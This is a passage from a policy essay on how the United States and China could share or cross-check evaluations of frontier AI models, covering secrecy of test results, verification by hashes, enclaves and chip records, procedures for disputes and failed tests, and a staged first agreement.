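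Other people assumed the worst, and the price of bitcoin fell. Segal points out in *What the NSA's Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means* that the government had explicitly said there was no immediate and widespread threat. But bitcoin relies on a 256-bit elliptic curve, so investors who had read Valsorda's analysis had some reason to worry.

A and B could face the same difficulty after a failed test. If the evaluator withheld the reason but advised laboratories to restrict orders of a particular material, experts could guess what the model had helped with. They might also guess wrongly, and nobody who knew the real reason would be free to correct them.

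### What a rival would have needed to hear

Britain, a close ally, learned more than the public did. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre heard of the discovery from the United States through classified channels. The centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use, but he would not name the algorithms.

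This gave the British public a useful second opinion. It would have carried little weight in Beijing, because the centre belongs to British intelligence and got its information from the Americans. Whitehouse also did not explain how anyone had checked the discovery. A month earlier, China's foreign ministry had dismissed the same centre's forecast of AI-assisted Chinese hacking as speculation without evidence, according to Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026).

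To protect its own networks, China would have needed to know which algorithms were weak, roughly what resources an attack would take and whether the replacements were sound, but not how to carry out the attack. The two companies addressed only whether the replacements were sound, and only for American standards. China's own standard for public-key encryption, SM2, normally uses a 256-bit elliptic curve, so it may also be vulnerable if Valsorda is right about curves of that size. The American assurances also don't cover the post-quantum standards that China began working on in 2025.

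Washington had reasons not to say more. If it named an algorithm, attackers would learn where to look and that the search was worth the effort. Warning China would reduce a danger, but American intelligence could also lose a way to read Chinese messages. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses and had kept them secret to exploit them, though only people with access to classified information can say.

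That advantage may not last long. Researchers in Finland and China credited Chinese AI models with helping to find 63 flaws, 25 of them critical, in technologies meant to protect data against future computers, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026). These flaws have no known connection to the secret American discovery, but they make it harder to assume that China could learn of similar weaknesses only by theft. Anthropic and OpenAI also note that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research.

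If the United States had wanted to convince China that its attack worked without revealing the method, it might have used a challenge. Chinese cryptographers could have created a new key for a shortened version of the algorithm that known attacks couldn't break but the new one perhaps could. If the Americans had recovered the key, China would have learned that the attack was real and roughly how powerful it was. There is no comparably safe way to demonstrate that a model can help with biological weapons.

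Secrecy can also keep a rival from learning that a government has held models back. VandeHei reports that the US government has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models without saying so. If that is right, China may have been safer as a result, but because it didn't know, it had no reason to hold back its own models in return. The secrecy may also increase. Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, relays a Reuters report that the NSA may require security clearances for AI work on cryptography and ask to see the findings first. American testers working under such rules could hardly share a discovery with Chinese colleagues in a joint evaluator.

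### Timing, replies and dissent

American officials had months to prepare before the public heard about the cryptographic weaknesses. A similar head start from a shared evaluator could give one government a military advantage, so both governments should receive the verdict at the same time.

A still needs a chance to correct mistakes first. Its engineers might notice a set-up error like the one in the Zero Energy test. Brundage and colleagues would give companies a structured opportunity to correct factual errors while preventing them from influencing the conclusions. To let B check that, the evaluator could work as follows:

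1. It finishes a draft and sends both governments the draft's hash, without the text.
2. It shows A the factual part, and A has ten days to reply. A may not release the model during that time.
3. It corrects any errors and attaches A's reply.
4. It sends both governments the final report, a list of the changes and the original draft, with any dangerous material removed from each before the evaluator calculates the hash.

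B can then use the hash to confirm that it has the real draft, and judge whether A's reply changed anything it should not have. Ten days would be too long if the model were already in public use and plainly dangerous. In that case the evaluator should warn both governments immediately, perhaps through the incident channel that Washington and Beijing are planning, and take A's reply afterwards.

A tester's signed objection should go to the same readers as the report, along with the team's answer. If the objection depends on a dangerous prompt, the public could be told that a tester disagreed, and cleared specialists from both sides could read the reasons at the test site. Henderson's assessment leaked, and a similar leak from an AI evaluator might include dangerous instructions that couldn't be withdrawn once they were public.

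### After a fail

A failed test puts A's model at greater risk of theft, because B's intelligence service can infer from it that the weights contain something valuable. A would need time to tighten security before the news spread, and the ten days it has to reply would give it some. During that time the evaluator would have to hide from B whether the model had passed, for example by allowing the same ten days after every test.

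The agreement should also set mild first consequences for a failed test in advance. A would hold back the model, add safeguards or retrain it, and submit the new version for another test. Only the two governments would know about the failure while A was complying. If A released the model anyway, the evaluator would tell other countries, because their people would then be in danger too. Thailand recovered from its failed audit through a similar process, although it took more than two years.

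B could still leak the result or use it to justify sanctions, and no procedure can rule that out. But the same evaluator will soon hold results about B's models, so B would have to expect A to do the same with those.

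## Which arrangement could the United States and China accept first?

The United States and China have agreed to hold talks about AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. As of early December 2026, they have not agreed on a shared evaluator. A first arrangement would have to build on what both governments have already accepted, which is mostly exchanging information with each other.

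### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The talks go back to President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. MacCarthy and Schonander report in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) that China's foreign ministry confirmed plans for an intergovernmental dialogue on 19 May. China announced the dialogue as a formal outcome of the summit, but the United States had not issued a matching statement when the Asia Society published *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

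China's commerce ministry said in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) that the first exchange took place during trade talks in September. Later that month President Xi visited Washington, and the two governments announced a continuing dialogue and the incident channel. Their announcements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

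On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This is the closest the talks have come to evaluation, but it was an American expectation and concerned testing methods rather than results. The Straits Times adds that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

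When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control. China's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what that meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

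Bessent reported one specific result, an understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In the same interview, he said American companies had to keep their lead, which he called the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, according to AsiaOne.

China wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI but is also willing to talk to Washington directly, according to its foreign ministry (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). Since Trump rejects global rules, direct technical contact is the main arrangement both governments now accept.

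### What other governments want

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a joint initiative of Finland's president and Norway's prime minister, asks for more than either the United States or China has offered. It calls for mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. It also asks UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

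By 21 September, leaders from 20 countries had signed, including Germany, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, along with the president of the European Commission. Neither Trump nor Xi had signed. The call does not settle who would decide whether a model had crossed a threshold, which is what A and B would argue about.

Leaders of nine countries and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) on 9 November. The countries include Britain, France, Japan and Canada, and the companies include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The American and Chinese governments did not sign, and neither did any Chinese company.

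The signatories promise to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format. They also endorse independent third-party evaluation, but the developers promise to support it only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and when it is consistent with existing arrangements. A company could therefore refuse an evaluator and still claim to be keeping its promise.

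The standard format may be the most useful part for A and B. If both institutes reported the same details, such as the number of attempts and the computing budget, they could see why their results differed. They could adopt the format without joining the declaration or accepting anyone's verdict.

### Checks instead of trust

In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026), a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, explains that China and the United States have different concerns about AI safety. Beijing sees an evaluation system built around American companies' closed models as inseparable from those companies' interests, while Washington finds little reassurance in a safety pledge that outsiders can't check. Dong thinks it is a mistake to wait for trust before cooperating, because Cold War arms control did not wait for it. Dong wants verification to be "continuous, independent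 and jointly designed" and based on the assumption that states will try to evade it.

Wagman (2026), at Harvard, similarly argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a safety pact doesn't need trust if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) proposes a joint technical working group that would meet regularly and could bring the two countries' evaluation methods closer together. Xiao, deputy director of Dong's research centre, also criticises Beijing for not publishing a clear agenda for the talks. Neither Tsinghua writer speaks for the Chinese government, but their articles show that scholars in Beijing can argue publicly for outside checks on AI models.

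Chinese and Western researchers have also begun to work out the details together. The Safe AI Forum published Shih, Song and colleagues' *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026) on 24 November, five days after the Shenzhen meeting. Its 12 authors include Lu Chuanying, Wang Dong, Jeffrey Ding and Sören Mindermann. The paper draws on past cooperation to explore what the two countries could verify together, and examines how to turn broad aims for AI into specific, checkable claims. It then discusses three complementary ways to check them, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure.

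In the running case, oversight could mean outside testers examining A's model and interviewing its engineers. Proof could mean a signed statement from an enclave or a zero-knowledge proof. Infrastructure could mean power meters and chip records that show how much computing A's data centres have done. The aim of keeping dangerous models from terrorists is too vague to check, but A could make narrower claims that B could check in these ways.

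| A's claim | How B could check it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| This model scored below 700 on the agreed test | Oversight: outside testers run the test. Proof: an enclave signs the verdict | The test may not have drawn out the model's full ability |
| Our public service runs only this model | Proof: the servers sign each answer with the model's hash | A may use a stronger model in private |
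| We have trained no other model above an agreed size | Infrastructure: meters and chip records account for the computing in declared data centres | A may have a hidden data centre |

The approaches complement each other. For example, A could prove that it ran the agreed test on a weak model, and chip records could show that it had also trained a much larger one.

Shih and colleagues also consider how the two countries could develop verification tools that both trust, since one country would be suspicious of any tool the other had built alone. They write that some methods are more mature than others, and that finding arrangements both countries accept will take more research, testing and consultation with officials and companies.

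Harack and colleagues think states could verify some AI agreements with existing hardware, and could verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. There is also some demand from industry. In July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*.

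An article in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, draws a less comfortable lesson from the 1963 nuclear test-ban talks. Negotiators failed to agree on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed left out underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive inspection. The United States and China might likewise agree to check released models but not unreleased ones. That would be easier to negotiate, but it would not help B find out about A's model before release.

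### Four ways to share the work

The main arrangements differ in who tests whose models. The table compares them on the four conditions, assuming that both governments largely follow the rules.

| Arrangement | Competence | Impartiality | Secrecy | Authenticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each side tests its own models by a shared protocol | Potentially high, because the testers can have full access | Poor, because each side judges itself | Good, because no foreign tester sees the model | Poor, because the other side can't tell which model was tested |
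| Each side tests the other's models | Limited by the access the host allows | Both testers are biased, but everyone knows in which direction | Poor without secure equipment | Better, because testers can watch the host load the model |
| Mixed teams test both sides' models | Potentially high, if the host's experts help | Better on facts than on verdicts | Poor without secure equipment | Better, for the same reason |
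| A standing international body tests both sides' models | Depends on its staff and its right of access | Potentially good, if neither side controls its money or staff | Depends on its staff and equipment | Better, if it can choose which models to test |

No arrangement scores well on everything, and the first two have nearly opposite strengths. None can detect a model that its owner has hidden.

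### Testing one's own models

Under a shared protocol, the two governments would agree on the abilities to test, the computing budget, the amount of further training and the score that counts as a breach. Each country's institute would test its own country's models, and the two institutes would exchange results.

This is a fairly small step beyond the exchange of methods that Bessent described. It would also suit American analysts who want the talks to stay modest, such as MacCarthy and Schonander, who argue against treating the talks as an arms control negotiation. They prefer what Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, calls a "parallel" approach, in which each country improves safety for its own reasons and tells the other what it has learned. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) considers approaches to testing for dangerous new abilities among the most valuable things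 the two countries could share.

The obvious problem is that A would be evaluating its own models. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief warns that self-reporting does not replace external oversight. B would doubt a pass from A's institute about as much as one from an evaluator it suspected A of controlling.

A could make a false report riskier for itself by sending B, on the day of each test, a hash of the weights and another of the complete test record. If B's scientists later gained access to the files, they could use the hashes to check whether A had replaced them. This would not expose a lie immediately, but A would have to keep the evidence of it or explain why the files were missing.

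The agreement could also let B repeat some of the tests. Suppose A reports on ten models a year, B may retest any four, chosen at random, and a repeated test catches 90 per cent of violations. B would then have a 36 per cent chance (0.4 × 0.9) of exposing a false report about one model. In one of the earlier examples based on Coe and Vaynman's work, catching a third of attempts was enough to deter cheating. With only three repeats, the chance would be 27 per cent, too low in that example.

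Repeating tests on the other country's models would be much easier for Washington than for Beijing. Almost all of China's models are open-weight, MacCarthy and Schonander note, so American testers can download them and rerun the whole test once they are released. Chinese testers can't do the same with closed American models. Beijing could therefore reasonably ask for something in return, such as a private interface to a released American model with its safety filters off.

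### Testing each other's models

The Uppsala treaty data show that rivals have usually preferred to inspect each other. But neither the United States nor China seems ready to let the other's testers examine an unreleased frontier model.

The US government has been restricting foreign access to American companies' best models. In June 2026 it limited access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos. By mid-July it had lifted the limits on Fable 5, but only approved American users could use the more capable Mythos 5. Anthropic had already refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. MacCarthy and Schonander quote the analyst Paul Triolo, who called Chinese access to such models "politically radioactive", even for defending computer networks. Testers from China would need a version without safeguards, which would be even harder to approve.

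Beijing has reason to worry about American testers too. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials have said the safety talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials who read this could easily conclude that American testers would be looking for more than whether a model can help someone make biological weapons.

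CAISI and Shanghai AI Laboratory already test released models from the other country without asking permission. They could make these tests fairer without giving up any secrets by sending draft results to the developer and allowing a week for corrections before publishing.

The two institutes would also learn whether they could handle a disagreement professionally. If they couldn't settle a dispute over a model that anyone can download, they would be very unlikely to settle one over a model that only its owner has seen.

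Before letting each other test unreleased models, both governments would want to attack the test equipment themselves and confirm that they can't break it. No existing enclave has passed such a trial.

### Mixed teams

A mixed team would give American and Chinese testers access to the same model and logs. If they disagreed about a score, they could find the cause together instead of exchanging reports.

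Such teams may be hard to staff. Xiao writes that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer chances to work together directly, and that they should be able to join technical discussions without fearing trouble with later travel or academic exchanges. Prospective testers would have more reason to worry, because their own security services would want to know what they had seen. The most capable people might stay away, and the governments could fill the places with officials they considered loyal.

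The last official talks before the current round also went badly, partly because of who attended. In Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts led by government officials, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the discussion drifted from AI risks to politics and trade.

Both problems would be smaller if the teams began with open-weight models in a third country. The testers would have no secret weights to steal, and the two governments could agree on the testers' names in advance and promise in writing not to penalise anyone for taking part. Xiao also suggests meetings in third countries or online. The Safe AI Forum paper shows that researchers from both sides can write about verification together, but they would find it harder to agree that a particular model had failed.

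Even that early work could show how much honest American and Chinese testers differ in their scores. Both countries would need to know this before they relied on a verdict about a secret model.

### A standing international body

A permanent body could build up its own staff, equipment and rules. It would also give other countries a say, which neither rival's institute can do. This arrangement is the closest to the institution in the Finnish-Norwegian call.

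Some proposals go much further than testing. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would halt the advance of dangerous AI abilities by restricting the scale of AI training and some kinds of research. Verification is a key part of the plan because the parties don't trust each other.

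Beijing's public statements are more favourable to international institutions than Washington's. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Xi's call for technological monitoring, early warning and "a consensus-based global governance framework". But a government that supports a global framework may still refuse to let foreign inspectors test its companies' models. MIRI also has an interest in showing that an agreement is possible.

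Trump's opposition to global regulation is the main obstacle at the moment. China would also object to some versions of such regulation. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will not accept a deal on the pace of AI development that leaves it permanently in second place. An international body that enforced a halt would probably keep China there if American models were ahead when the halt began.

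A body that only measured models would avoid part of both objections. It could report the results to the two governments and let them decide how to respond, so it would have no power to regulate anyone. The limit in the running case also requires safeguards rather than a halt, so the country that was behind could still catch up. Trump might still reject this version, because a measurement that other governments can see creates pressure to act.

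Such a body would also take years to set up. Governments would have to negotiate its budget, its immunities and its right of access, and the AI abilities that worried them at the start might be ordinary by the time it opened. It makes more sense to create it later, as a permanent institution that uses methods that have already worked.

### A network instead of one overseer

In *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, Komaitis (2026) supports the demand for independent testing in the Finnish-Norwegian call but doubts the need for a new central institution. No single organisation runs the internet. One sets technical standards, regional ones distribute addresses, and another coordinates domain names.

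Komaitis gives internet security as the clearest example. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer, disrupted large parts of the internet, and the response was badly coordinated. An emergency team was set up afterwards, but it did not become a worldwide authority. Countries and companies built their own teams, and in 1990 a forum connected them so they could share what they learned.

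For AI, Komaitis wants many countries to have institutes that can test models and challenge companies' claims. No government could then capture the whole system by controlling one office. Shared standards would make an evaluation in London comparable with one in Nairobi. The institutes would also need accreditation, secure ways to exchange information and controlled access to models.

The internet comparison is weaker for rivals. Network operators wanted to stop the worm because it threatened all of them. A state whose model exceeds a limit may want to hide this, and a network can't make it open its data centres. Beijing would also have little reason to respect a majority vote in the existing network of government institutes, which began without China.

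Each institute could publish its own result, so the network would not have to vote. Governments could then see whether institutes in, say, Singapore and Kenya agreed with the American and Chinese ones. Access would still depend on the rivals' consent, so a network could be most useful for released models. For closed models, the rivals could choose two or three accredited institutes and give them the same limited access. This would be quicker than creating an international body, but those institutes would then face the same questions about staff, money and spies.

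### A first agreement

Testing one's own models by a shared protocol is the arrangement both governments could most easily accept first. It needs no global regulator and no foreign access to secret weights. It also satisfies B least, so it would be worth much more if the agreement said what should follow:

1. The two institutes exchange test methods, run them on the same open-weight model and publish the results in the same format. For biological risk they use harmless stand-in tasks and keep their sensitive questions to themselves.
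2. Each institute tests its own country's new models before release and sends the other the verdict, a description of the test and the hashes.
3. Each side may repeat a fixed number of the other's tests every year. The repeats begin with released models and extend to unreleased ones once both governments accept the equipment.
4. If the repeats work, the governments move the staff and equipment into a permanent joint body, and other countries may join.

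The first step would probably be safe enough to begin within months, as long as the institutes kept their best elicitation techniques out of the exchange. The second would give B a record but not much assurance. B would first get real evidence about an unreleased model in the third step, which requires hardware that both rivals could trust. No such hardware exists yet.

The governments might stop after the second step. Each could then tell its public that the other's models had passed a test, when the other had only said they had. To prevent this, the agreement could set a deadline for the repeats to begin and let the exchange of verdicts lapse if they don't. Either side could still miss the deadline, but it would lose the other's reports.

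The meeting in Miami could show whether the two governments are ready even for the first step. Another promise to exchange best practices would add little to what Bessent said in November. The governments could instead commit to a specific test, naming an open-weight model, the two institutes that would test it and a date for publishing the results. This would be a small commitment, but anyone could check whether they had kept it.
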